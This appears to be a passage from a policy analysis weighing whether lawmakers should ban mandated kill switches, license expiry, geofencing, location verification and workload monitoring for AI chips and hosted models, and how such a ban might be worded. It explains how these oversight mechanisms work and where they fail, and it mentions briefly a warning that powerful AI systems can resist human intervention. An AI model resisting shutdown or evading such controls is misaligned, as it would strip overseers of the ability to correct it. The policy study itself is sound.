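With an expiring license, the authority can disable a chip by declining to renew the license, without sending a shutdown signal. The chip also stops working if the authority goes bankrupt or its office loses power for long enough. An expiring license is a kill switch in substance because it lets someone other than the user disable the device remotely, but a drafter who thinks of a kill switch as a shutdown command would miss it. Infobae reported that Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced processors and make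 each processor verify its license before connecting.

Geofencing adds a condition about location. It requires a way to determine where the chip is and a mechanism that restricts the chip if it is somewhere it isn't permitted. That mechanism could be an expiring license that the authority renews only for chips in permitted countries.

A required mechanism could restrict a chip without switching it off completely. A policy proposal titled *conditional export controls on ai chips* includes an option to slow communication between chips, so that a buyer could use them for smaller jobs but not to train a large model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar limit on how many chips can work together. Such a limit might not affect a university with eight chips. The drafter of a ban on kill switches has to decide whether it should cover partial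 restrictions like these, because the word "disable" alone leaves that unclear.

A license request reveals which chip sent it and roughly how much that chip computes. A geofence might also reveal the chip's location, but it does not have to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor alongside the AI chip. The processor would measure its own position and disclose only that it is in a permitted area.

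The authority can easily reverse a license-based shutdown by issuing a new license. The user may still lose any training progress made since the last saved copy, and a hospital that relied on the chip can't get the lost hours back. An engineer could also design a switch that disables a chip permanently. Anyone describing a proposed requirement should state which kind of shutdown it involves, because a permanent shutdown made by mistake would leave the owner with a useless chip.

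Accounts differ widely on how close these mechanisms are to use. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* counts geofencing among relatively mature methods, while Ansari puts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. The two probably use different standards. Restricting a cooperative customer's device by location is routine engineering, but an export control has to hold against an owner who wants to break it.

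Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which counts a chip's computations and would support an expiring license. Widespread deployment would take another 4 years, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Another group that Ansari cites found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and Nvidia has stated that its chips contain no kill switches. A ban on requiring kill switches would therefore forbid officials from demanding something that manufacturers would first have to invent.

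The design's main security risk is that whoever holds the authority's signing key has power over every chip that depends on its licenses. The key would therefore need protection for as long as the chips stayed in service. How much weight to give this risk is part of deciding whether a ban is warranted.

### Location verification by signal delay

The leading method of location verification uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its own secret key, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back. The landmark times the round trip. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

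The timing works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in that time:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 kilometers of the landmark, and 10 milliseconds means it is within 1,000. If part of the route might not be fiber, the safe assumption is that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a 1-millisecond round trip shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometers.

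Round trips take longer than the distance alone would require because cables bend around hills and property lines, network equipment holds each message briefly, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose a chip is 60 kilometers from the landmark in a straight line but 90 kilometers away by cable. Light takes 0.9 milliseconds to make the round trip through the cable. If equipment and signing add 0.6 milliseconds, the measured total is 1.5 milliseconds, which places the chip within 150 kilometers. This limit is correct but loose, and the operator can tighten it by subtracting the shortest time in which a chip could sign the message. Subtracting too much would make the circle too small, and a chip whose location was reported truthfully could then appear to be somewhere else.

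A quick reply is thus good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because distance or network congestion could cause the delay. A law that treated every slow reply as smuggling would punish people for bad internet connections, so a slow reply is better used as a reason for a phone call or an inspection. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* defends even imperfect checks because early signs of suspicious activity would let export officials act faster and choose better targets.

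Whether the estimate is precise enough depends on what the law requires it to show. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the southernmost province of China, so a landmark in Singapore can rule out mainland China with any round trip under about 19 milliseconds over fiber, which leaves plenty of time for slow equipment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, has instead described verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. Fifty miles is 80 kilometers, which allows only 0.8 milliseconds for the whole exchange, including the signature. The country-level check looks easily achievable. The 50-mile check would need landmarks close to every data center and either very fast signing or a reliable allowance for signing time.

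#### Prototypes and Nvidia's tool

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that researchers have already built a rudimentary version for H100 chips. The demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that located a rented cloud machine using public measurement services. The researchers checked the measured delays against the true data-center location and 11 decoys around the world. The delays were consistent with the true site and ruled out 9 of the decoys, so the method narrowed the possibilities to three locations. In a related measurement, 169 probes around the world got a response from the machine, and one of them reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong. The method discarded that result by looking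 for the location that fit the measurements from most probes. An official system would also need accurate records of where its own probes are.

Another part of the problem is knowing which chip is replying. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognizing a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. They identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests, and a national registry might hold millions of chips.

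Nvidia has come closest to an everyday product. Its software estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and began as an optional tool that customers could install themselves, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. Some overseas cloud providers must now use this tool, called Fleet Intelligence, and its results will be used in Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Chip Security Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, but never put it in writing. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, so the argument that country-level checks are unworkable now looks weak.

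In every version, a chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored.

#### Cost

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published findings comparing the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks, in which a server times a chip's reply. The summary in CSET's *export controls* concludes that ping-based checks are more cost-effective, and that the best system would probably supplement them with small numbers of inspections. Inspections would help because an inspector can find out why a reply was slow.

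Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, would cost under $1 million. A network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. That range traces back to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has promoted the method since 2024 and where Grunewald works, so the newer paper does not independently confirm it. An earlier IAPS summary, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, put the cost of setting up and maintaining a software-only system for several years at less than $1 million. The estimates differ severalfold, but even the highest is small compared with what the chips sell for.

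Estimates of how long it would take vary more. IAPS has suggested as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald count the method among those that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but allows two to four years. The longer period might be because it concerns treaties between states, which would have more reason than an ordinary customer to distrust the results. A statutory deadline should depend on how much assurance the legislature wants.

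#### What leaves the chip

The basic exchange discloses a chip's identity and its approximate distance from a landmark. Transformer reported that it does not reveal the chip's exact address or the data the chip is processing. The CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would hold the location data without sending the government a live feed, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

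A product that checks a chip's location can collect more data than the check needs. Nvidia described its software as a way to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of a customer's whole fleet, TRT World reported, because it was also selling a management tool. A drafter who reads only the academic description of delay-based checks would underestimate what such a product sends to its maker. A legislature that wants to allow location checks without the other monitoring can limit the data that a mandatory check may collect.

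### Workload monitoring

Cloud companies already do the simplest kind of workload monitoring for billing. They record how many chips a customer used and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. Ansari rates using these records as deployable now, but with the limitation that each provider sees only its own customers and nobody sees privately owned machines. Providers could total a customer's chip-hours and give a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code.

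A more ambitious approach uses statistical software, called a classifier, to predict the type of work from such signals. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in settings where users had no reason to hide their work. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms if training jobs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job. It would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so half of its alarms would be false. The classifier also can't identify which training runs are dangerous or illegal, which is what a regulator would want to know.

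Power meters are even cruder. Training BLOOM, a large open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A meter would easily detect that, but a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting training from power use.

Monitoring could also be built into the chip. The H100 already has counters for calculations, memory use and data traffic, but they were designed for debugging and are a weak way to check whether an uncooperative owner is complying. The secure processor proposed for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would be stronger because it would monitor every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Like other on-chip meters, it still needs years of development.

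Such a processor would be easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but Ansari calls it a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that hardware that controls the connections between chips could help protect a developer's model weights from theft. The same component might therefore protect a data center against one threat while making it more vulnerable to another, so a description should name the threat as well as the device.

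These forms of monitoring differ greatly in what they disclose. A regulator would learn little more from a total of chip-hours than from an invoice, but a record of every instruction could expose a developer's methods. For end-use checks on export-controlled chips, Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to each customer as moderately effective and relatively invasive. They rate delay-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive. These are the judgments of two supporters of verification, but their ranking by invasiveness seems right, since the country a chip is in is usually less sensitive than what the chip is used for.

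Monitoring alone does not stop a chip from running, but some proposals add a cap that halts the chip after a set number of calculations. The meter that counts those calculations then becomes the trigger for a kill switch, even if the bill mentions only "monitoring". A drafter should describe the meter and the cap separately, because a legislature could sensibly allow one and forbid the other.

### The four mechanisms compared

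The table gives the usual answers for each mechanism. A particular bill or product may differ, especially in the data it collects.

| Mechanism | Who can trigger it? | On what signal? | What stops? | What data leaves? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | The company's own decision, or an order after a covered incident | The hosted model, one of its capabilities or certain accounts, but not copies of released weights held by others | Incident reports, and evidence that the company obeyed an order | Yes. The company must preserve the weights, so it can restart the model |
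| Chip disabling, expiring licenses and geofencing | Whoever sends commands, issues licenses or sets the boundary | A command, a missing renewal or a location outside the boundary | The whole chip or some of its functions, whatever it is running | License requests and possibly location | Usually, with a new license or command, unless the design disables the chip permanently |
| Location verification by signal delay | The landmark's operator, or a chip owner whom officials ask to run a check | The time the chip takes to return a signed reply | Nothing | The chip's identity and approximate location, plus whatever else the product collects | There is nothing to restart, but nobody can take back disclosed data |
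| Workload monitoring | The cloud provider, or whoever controls the meter | Usage records, power use or counts made on the chip | Nothing, unless the law adds a cap | Anything from total chip-hours to details of the computation | There is nothing to restart without a cap, but nobody can take back disclosed data |

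## Deciding whether a ban is warranted

Most published criticism of AI kill switches concerns whether the law should require them. Someone drafting a ban must also decide whether it is better than staying silent and leaving the decision to an agency. Even a successful argument against a mandate may give no reason to prefer a ban over silence.

### A single point of failure

Anyone who stole control of a switch that can disable every exported chip could disable them all. This is the main objection in NVIDIA's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, and it called built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA argues that good security layers several safeguards so that one weakness cannot bring down the whole system.

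Nvidia would have to build the switch into the chips it sells, so independent support for its argument matters. Most of that support comes from an older dispute over government access to encrypted messages. In 1993 the National Security Agency (NSA) developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls and data but let the government obtain the keys. Only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

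In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep the encryption while making the government's access fail. Critics of AI kill switches often misdescribe the flaw as a way for outsiders to use the government's access themselves. The equivalent for an AI chip is a smuggler who defeats the kill switch and keeps computing. Blaze's finding is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from a kill switch mandate, but it is little evidence that hackers could exploit the switch.

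*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence. Its fifteen authors, including Blaze, opposed laws that would make technology companies guarantee police access to encrypted data. Part of their case concerns the secrecy of old messages and doesn't apply to a switch that reads nothing, but two other points do. First, each new feature can interact with existing ones in ways that create weaknesses, and a feature that works in secret is hard to test. Second, access credentials become a target, because a thief who obtains them gets all the power of their owner. Engineers would normally keep such valuable credentials offline or split them among several people, but that is too slow for police who want rapid access.

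Using a chip kill switch to stop a dangerous model is urgent, but using one to disable a smuggled chip can usually wait a few days. For smuggled chips, the authority could therefore require officials from three agencies to combine their parts of a key. An expiring license is harder to protect this way because somebody has to keep signing renewals.

Mandated access has failed in practice. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people wiretapped 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through the lawful-access feature of a Vodafone telephone switch. Abelson and colleagues also report that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet government wiretap rules, it found security problems in all of them.

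A more recent American case is less clear. Schneier on Security's *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024) discusses a report that Chinese hackers in US broadband networks might have reached the wiretap systems that federal law has required since 1994. Federal agencies later confirmed that the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests, according to The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*. This does not establish that the hackers got in through the required systems.

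All these cases involve eavesdropping, whereas a kill switch threatens availability. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece from August 2026, concedes this limit to the comparison. The difference matters because a wiretap can run unnoticed for ten months, while owners would notice thousands of disabled chips within minutes and the authority could issue new licenses. Quick recovery lowers the expected harm but does little about the worst case, because losing air-traffic radar for even a few minutes could be dangerous, and an attacker could steal the key unnoticed and save it for a war.

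The security argument against requiring a kill switch is weaker for models that a developer hosts itself. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that the AI Kill Switch Act would create new dangers for critical infrastructure, and they favor rigorous testing and resilient systems instead. But a developer can already stop a model it hosts by turning off its servers, so the bill would create little new for hackers to steal.

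The bill would let federal officials order a shutdown, which they might do in response to a false alarm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that businesses could lose workflows overnight if officials acted too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller companies would probably suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. A well-drafted mandate would reduce that risk without a ban by including clear standards for an order and a tested backup.

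### Abuse by governments

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls a mandated kill switch over information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because critics feared that government control over the internet could threaten speech.

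The danger extends beyond the government that first requires the mechanism. Abelson and colleagues expected other countries to follow any American or British demand for access to encrypted data, and asked whether a British developer with users in China would also have to give the Chinese police access. A chipmaker that builds a switch for the US government could similarly find it hard to refuse when another government whose market it needs asks for one.

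Supporters of a mandate can reply that the law would limit the power. The AI Kill Switch Act allows a federal order only after a listed incident, and a court can review it. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still find it dangerously unclear who would trigger AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Better drafting could settle much of this, but preventing the capability from being built is a stronger protection than regulating its use, because a later legislature could loosen the limits when the switch was already in the chips.

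If kill switches were banned, officials would still have other ways to stop hosted models. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, even though there was no kill-switch law. A ban would have more effect on chips, because officials have no comparable way to stop a processor in somebody else's building.

### The trust of foreign buyers

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export restrictions. The Trump administration had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. The regulator also referred to US lawmakers' call for tracking in exported chips.

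Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, noted that the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, had not advanced in Congress. A proposal alone therefore gave a foreign regulator grounds to question the product.

This makes trust an unusually direct argument for a ban. If buyers worry about what Congress or an agency might require next year, a seller can point to an explicit ban to reassure them, which it can't do if the law doesn't address the question. CyberScoop's article extends the point to Europe, where governments already fear that Washington could shut off American technology and are developing alternatives.

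The H20 episode is weak evidence that a ban would reassure anyone. Beijing has reasons to steer buyers toward Chinese chips, and nobody outside the regulator can tell how much of its concern was genuine. A law against requiring kill switches would not disprove a claim that Nvidia had secretly installed them. The regulator also objected to tracking, and the Chip Security Act would encourage tracking even with its kill-switch clause.

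A former congressman gives a different precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defense bill that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the US rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

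The satellite story shows that buyers will pay to avoid American control, but they were avoiding licensing rules, not a device inside the product. The Huawei figures are even less useful here. The US government already restricts what Nvidia can sell in China, and the company has told investors to expect no revenue there, Eastland reported. A kill switch might put sales at risk mostly in countries that can still choose between American chips and others.

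CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, argues that verifying chips' locations would help trade rather than hurt it. If officials can't tell where chips go, they have to restrict exports to whole regions, which also drives customers toward China. Verification would let them approve more sales. A kill switch might have the same effect, since an exporting country could take more risks with chips it could disable. A buyer might prefer a chip with a kill switch to no chip at all, but probably not to a chip that is only tracked.

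Nvidia's conduct suggests that customers will tolerate tracking. As presented in December 2025, its optional tracking software could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, observed that smugglers could decline to use it.

By November 2026, Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enroll to get official partner status and its preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia's wider requirement for overseas cloud providers followed at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans to inspect delivered chips in person but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

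It is too early to know whether the requirement will reduce Nvidia's sales. The company evidently expects most customers to accept it, which weakens the case for banning mandatory location checks. That expectation is much less informative about kill switches, because Nvidia still rejects remote disabling.

### A ceiling on safety effort

Thierer also objects that companies would treat the required mechanism as the most they had to do. He told Reason that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where developers meet the government's standard and then stop competing to exceed it.

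His supporting example is the American drone industry, which he says slow approvals held back while China's grew. This is evidence about delay, but it doesn't show companies reducing their safety work to a legal minimum. The seat-belt interlock fits his argument better, because most carmakers installed it instead of airbags, probably to save money.

Supporters of the bill see its purpose as setting a minimum standard. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but would establish an emergency baseline for every frontier developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, holds that no company should deploy an advanced model without a reliable off switch. A minimum standard improves safety if some developers have no reliable switch today, even if the best developers do nothing more.

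Whether the minimum becomes a ceiling depends on how the law treats a company that has met it. A statute would encourage companies to stop at the minimum if it made an approved switch a complete defense against liability, but not if it added the switch to a general duty to prevent harm. The ceiling argument is therefore mostly a reason to write a mandate carefully, and it supports a ban only where officials would probably accept the switch as a substitute for something better.

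### The case against a ban

A ban on a named mechanism turns a current engineering judgment into law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson warns that early technology statutes can lock in early designs, and that agencies find their own rules increasingly hard to update. He is criticizing regulation in general, and would rather rely on long-standing law such as liability for harm. But a ban is also a technology-specific statute, and it is even harder to update than an agency rule because only the legislature can change it.

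A judgment that a technical measure is unworkable can quickly become outdated, as location tracking shows. About eight months after the chip industry warned that the Chip Security Act might be unworkable, Nvidia introduced its own tracking requirement. If Congress had accepted the warning and banned mandatory location checks, the main technical reason for the ban would have stopped being valid within a year.

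Supporters of a kill-switch ban can answer that even a working kill switch gives somebody power over other people's chips, so experience showing that it works would not resolve their objection, as it could resolve doubts about an unproven tracker. This is a good answer to claims that technical progress will remove the problem altogether. But progress could make that power safer, for example by splitting the key or limiting how many chips one command can disable, so whether a ban is warranted is partly an engineering question.

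#### Losing an option before anyone knows its value

The Senate's version of the Chip Security Act included a study of further chip mechanisms, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law saw as a step toward a mandatory kill switch. The study could equally have produced evidence against requiring one.

A ban on requiring kill switches might discourage research on them even if it does not forbid it, because companies have less reason to develop a secure switch that regulators cannot require. The evidence that would justify lifting the ban might then never appear. Legislators can counter this by funding the research while the ban is in force.

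#### Helping companies avoid any effective rule

A company that dislikes a safety objective may find it easier to attack each means of reaching it than to oppose the objective itself. The CAIS Action Fund makes a similar accusation against the chip industry. It says trade groups wanted proof that tracking worked at global scale before Congress required it, although nobody could produce that proof without deploying it. The Fund also points out that chipmakers profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up.

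Nvidia has fought other restrictions too. According to Eastland, Senator Jim Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips.

A self-interested argument can still be correct, and Abelson and colleagues, who had no chips to sell, raised many of the same security concerns. The CAIS Action Fund welcomes the kill-switch clause and uses it to answer Nvidia's objections and defend the rest of the bill. A narrow ban can therefore help a safety law pass. Legislators can test a company's motives by asking which effective method it would accept instead. A company that names one and agrees to be bound by it deserves more sympathy than one that objects to every method.

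#### Duplicating the agency's own duties

The executive order on rulemaking already requires federal agencies to weigh costs and benefits. If a kill switch would do more harm than good, a competent agency should reject it without a ban from Congress. The agency would also have more technical staff than a congressional committee, and it could decide later, with better evidence.

But the order is only an instruction from the president, who can change it, and it gives companies no right to sue. Courts can require agencies to explain their decisions, as the Supreme Court did in the State Farm case on airbags. That protection is weaker for exports, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual rules on public comment and court review. A kill-switch requirement issued under that act might therefore take effect with little outside scrutiny. Ordinary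 rulemaking can also go badly wrong, as it did with the interlock.

### Comparing a mandate, silence and a ban

The table assumes the agency already has the legal power to require the mechanism. If it does not, a ban has the same immediate effect as legislative silence, although a ban might still reassure buyers.

| Choice | If the mechanism does more harm than good | If it does more good than harm | Who can change course? |
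|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate in a statute | The harm continues until the legislature acts | The public gets the benefit as products come into use | The legislature |
| Silence | Harm follows only if the agency requires the mechanism or a company adopts it | The benefit also depends on the agency or a company | The agency or the legislature |
| Ban on requiring it | Harm follows only if a company adopts it voluntarily | The public loses the benefit unless a company adopts it voluntarily | The legislature |

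Lieu and Moran have a good reason to mandate shutdown controls for AI models rather than leave them out of the law. Lieu's office warned that powerful systems can resist human intervention, and a control can't help in an emergency unless someone has already built it. Thierer doubts that the government could use the bill to resolve such emergencies quickly. If he is right, that is a reason not to require the control, but a poor reason to forbid officials from ever requiring it, because a useless precaution mainly wastes money.

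Abelson and colleagues in effect recommended that the law stay silent. They wanted anyone proposing access to encrypted data to present concrete technical requirements that others could test, and they told legislators to reject proposals that lacked them. The US government had dropped its push for stored keys in 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies. Rejection worked then, but it did not settle the matter, and many of the same experts had to make their case again fifteen years later, from a weaker position than a ban would have given them.

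#### An example with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that smuggled chips create a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $100 billion, and that a mandatory kill switch would prevent 30 percent of such disasters. Suppose the switch also creates a 2 percent chance each year that a hacker or an official wrongly shuts down many chips, at a cost of $20 billion.

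harm avoided = 1% × 30% × $100 billion = $300 million a year

harm caused = 2% × $20 billion = $400 million a year

The switch does $100 million more harm than good each year, even before anyone pays to build it. A mandate would be a mistake.

Now suppose engineers find a reliable way to split the key among several holders. This cuts the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 2 percent to 0.5 percent and changes nothing else.

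harm caused = 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million a year

The switch now does $200 million more good than harm each year. Its benefits exceed its harms whenever the chance of a wrongful shutdown is below 1.5 percent. If the agency would otherwise have required the switch, a ban costs $200 million each year it is in force, or $2 billion over a decade.

Comparing a ban with silence takes one more step, because the two differ only if the agency would have acted. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the agency would require the switch while it was still harmful, and a 70 percent chance that it would do so after the improvement. Without the improvement, the ban saves an average of $20 million a year (20 percent of $100 million). With it, the ban loses an average of $140 million a year (70 percent of $200 million). If *q* is the chance that the improvement arrives, the ban is better than silence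 when:

20 × (1 − *q*) > 140 × *q*, so *q* < 12.5%

In this example, Congress should ban the requirement only if it thinks the chance of such an improvement is below one in eight, even though the evidence available today is against the switch. The threshold would rise to one in three if the agency were less careful and had a 50 percent chance of requiring the switch whether or not the improvement occurred. The ban would then save $50 million without the improvement and lose $100 million with it.

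Lost trust also strengthens the case for a ban. In the example of the careful agency, suppose that fear of a future mandate costs American companies $40 million a year under silence, and that a ban would end that fear. The ban is then better whenever *q* is below 37.5 percent, three times the original threshold. The security argument is mainly a reason to oppose the mandate, but lost trust is a cost of silence itself.

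Real figures would be much less certain. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, identified only $13.4 million worth of particular Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The group also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to a single Singapore-based company, which denies wrongdoing. If estimates of past smuggling are this hard to reconcile, nobody can put a precise probability on a future disaster. The calculation can still help identify which assumption the decision depends on.

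It also leaves out that part of a mistake can last as long as the affected chips do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that older chips could keep a vulnerability after the rules change. Similarly, if a ban is lifted, chips sold while it was in force might have no way to accept a switch later.

### When a ban is better than silence

A ban is warranted only if an agency has, or is likely to get, the power to require the mechanism, and there is some sign that it would use that power badly. An agency is more likely to use it badly when public scrutiny is weak or when there is pressure to act quickly after an incident. Banning an idea that no official is considering achieves little and could block a useful version of it later.

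The main harm should also come from what the mechanism is meant to do. A switch that gives someone central control over other people's machines is dangerous even when it works perfectly. An unreliable sensor or a high price is a weaker reason for a ban because engineers may fix either within a few years.

Other ways of reaching the objective must be available, and regulators must be able to require them. Otherwise the legislature is giving up part of the objective and should admit it. A ban becomes more attractive if fear that the technique will be mandated is already reducing sales or cooperation, provided that the people who are afraid would trust the law to prevent a mandate.

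A ban on requiring chips to have kill switches as a measure against smuggling comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Officials can use audits and location checks instead, and the power to disable foreign customers' chips would worry buyers no matter how well it worked. The case for a ban is weaker if it also covers emergencies, because nobody has another good way to stop a dangerous model on hardware that its developer doesn't control. When a developer hosts its own model, requiring it to be able to shut the model down, or leaving the matter out of the law, is better than a ban. The developer already has most of that power, and the main risks come from how officials might use it, which the law can limit directly.

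## Choosing the operative words of a ban

A legislature drafting a ban can choose among phrases such as "may not require", "may not require or allow" and "may not be construed to direct". Legislators could present any of these as a ban in a press release, but they leave officials with very different amounts of discretion. A good test of any wording is what a determined official could still do once it took effect.

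### Legal forms from strongest to weakest

The strongest wording denies that the power exists. In February 2011, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, the successor to a 2010 bill that critics had called an internet kill switch. Under the 2011 bill, neither the president nor any other federal officer or employee "shall have the authority to shut down the Internet". This would have applied despite section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close or take over communications facilities in wartime. Naming section 706 was good drafting, because a government lawyer looking for the power would have checked that section first.

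The rest of the sentence was weaker than its verb, because the internet consists of many networks and an order to disconnect one of them arguably would not "shut down the Internet". The senators also kept a separate emergency power over critical infrastructure in the same bill. The bill never became law, so no court had to decide what the phrase meant.

A prohibition addressed to an agency is the next strongest form. From 1994 to 2012, the seat-belt interlock provision used the words "require or allow", which kept the agency from giving the device any credit, even when a company wanted to use it. Under the present wording, "may not require", the agency can list the device as an approved option, recommend it or reward its use.

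Congress can also restrict funding. In June 2014 the House voted 293 to 123 to attach an amendment associated with Representatives Thomas Massie and Zoe Lofgren to the annual defense spending bill. Part of it would have barred the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency from using the bill's funds to "mandate or request" that a company alter its product to allow surveillance of its users, with an exception for the 1994 wiretap law. "Request" covers informal pressure, which "require" does not, and a company that depends on government contracts may find a request hard to refuse. But the amendment did not name the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and it would have lasted only as long as the year's funding. Congress left it out of the final spending law that December.

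Australia's social media minimum age law, passed in 2024, restricts firms. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, but they may collect government-issued identification or use accredited digital ID services for that purpose only if they also offer users a reasonable alternative. A similar rule for chips would let a manufacturer sell a processor with a kill switch only if the buyer could choose something else instead, such as regular audits. This would protect a customer whose supplier insists on the kill switch. How well such a rule protects people depends largely on what counts as reasonable, since some would rather show a passport than have a platform scan their face.

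A rule of construction is the weakest form of ban because it only rules out an interpretation of a statute. It can defeat the argument that the statute already requires an agency to mandate a device, but it doesn't forbid the agency from mandating one.

| Operative words | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No officer "shall have the authority" to do it | 2011 internet bill, never enacted | Acts that fall outside the description of the forbidden one |
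| "May not require or allow" | Interlock provision, 1994 to 2012 | A firm may add the device, but it earns no credit toward compliance |
| "May not require" | Interlock provision since 2012 | The agency may approve, recommend or reward the device |
| No funds may be used for it | 2014 surveillance amendment, passed only by the House | Action by other agencies, with other money or in a later year |
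| A firm must offer an alternative | Australian rule on government ID | The firm may use the mechanism with anyone who accepts it |
| "May not be construed to" direct it | Chip Security Act clause | Anything the statute or another law permits |

This ranking assumes that the provisions cover similar conduct for a similar time. During the year it lasts, a funding bar that covers requests can restrain an agency more than "may not require" does. The Australian rule is less strict than a flat denial of government power, but it applies to private companies, which the flat denial does not.

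### How the chip clause changed

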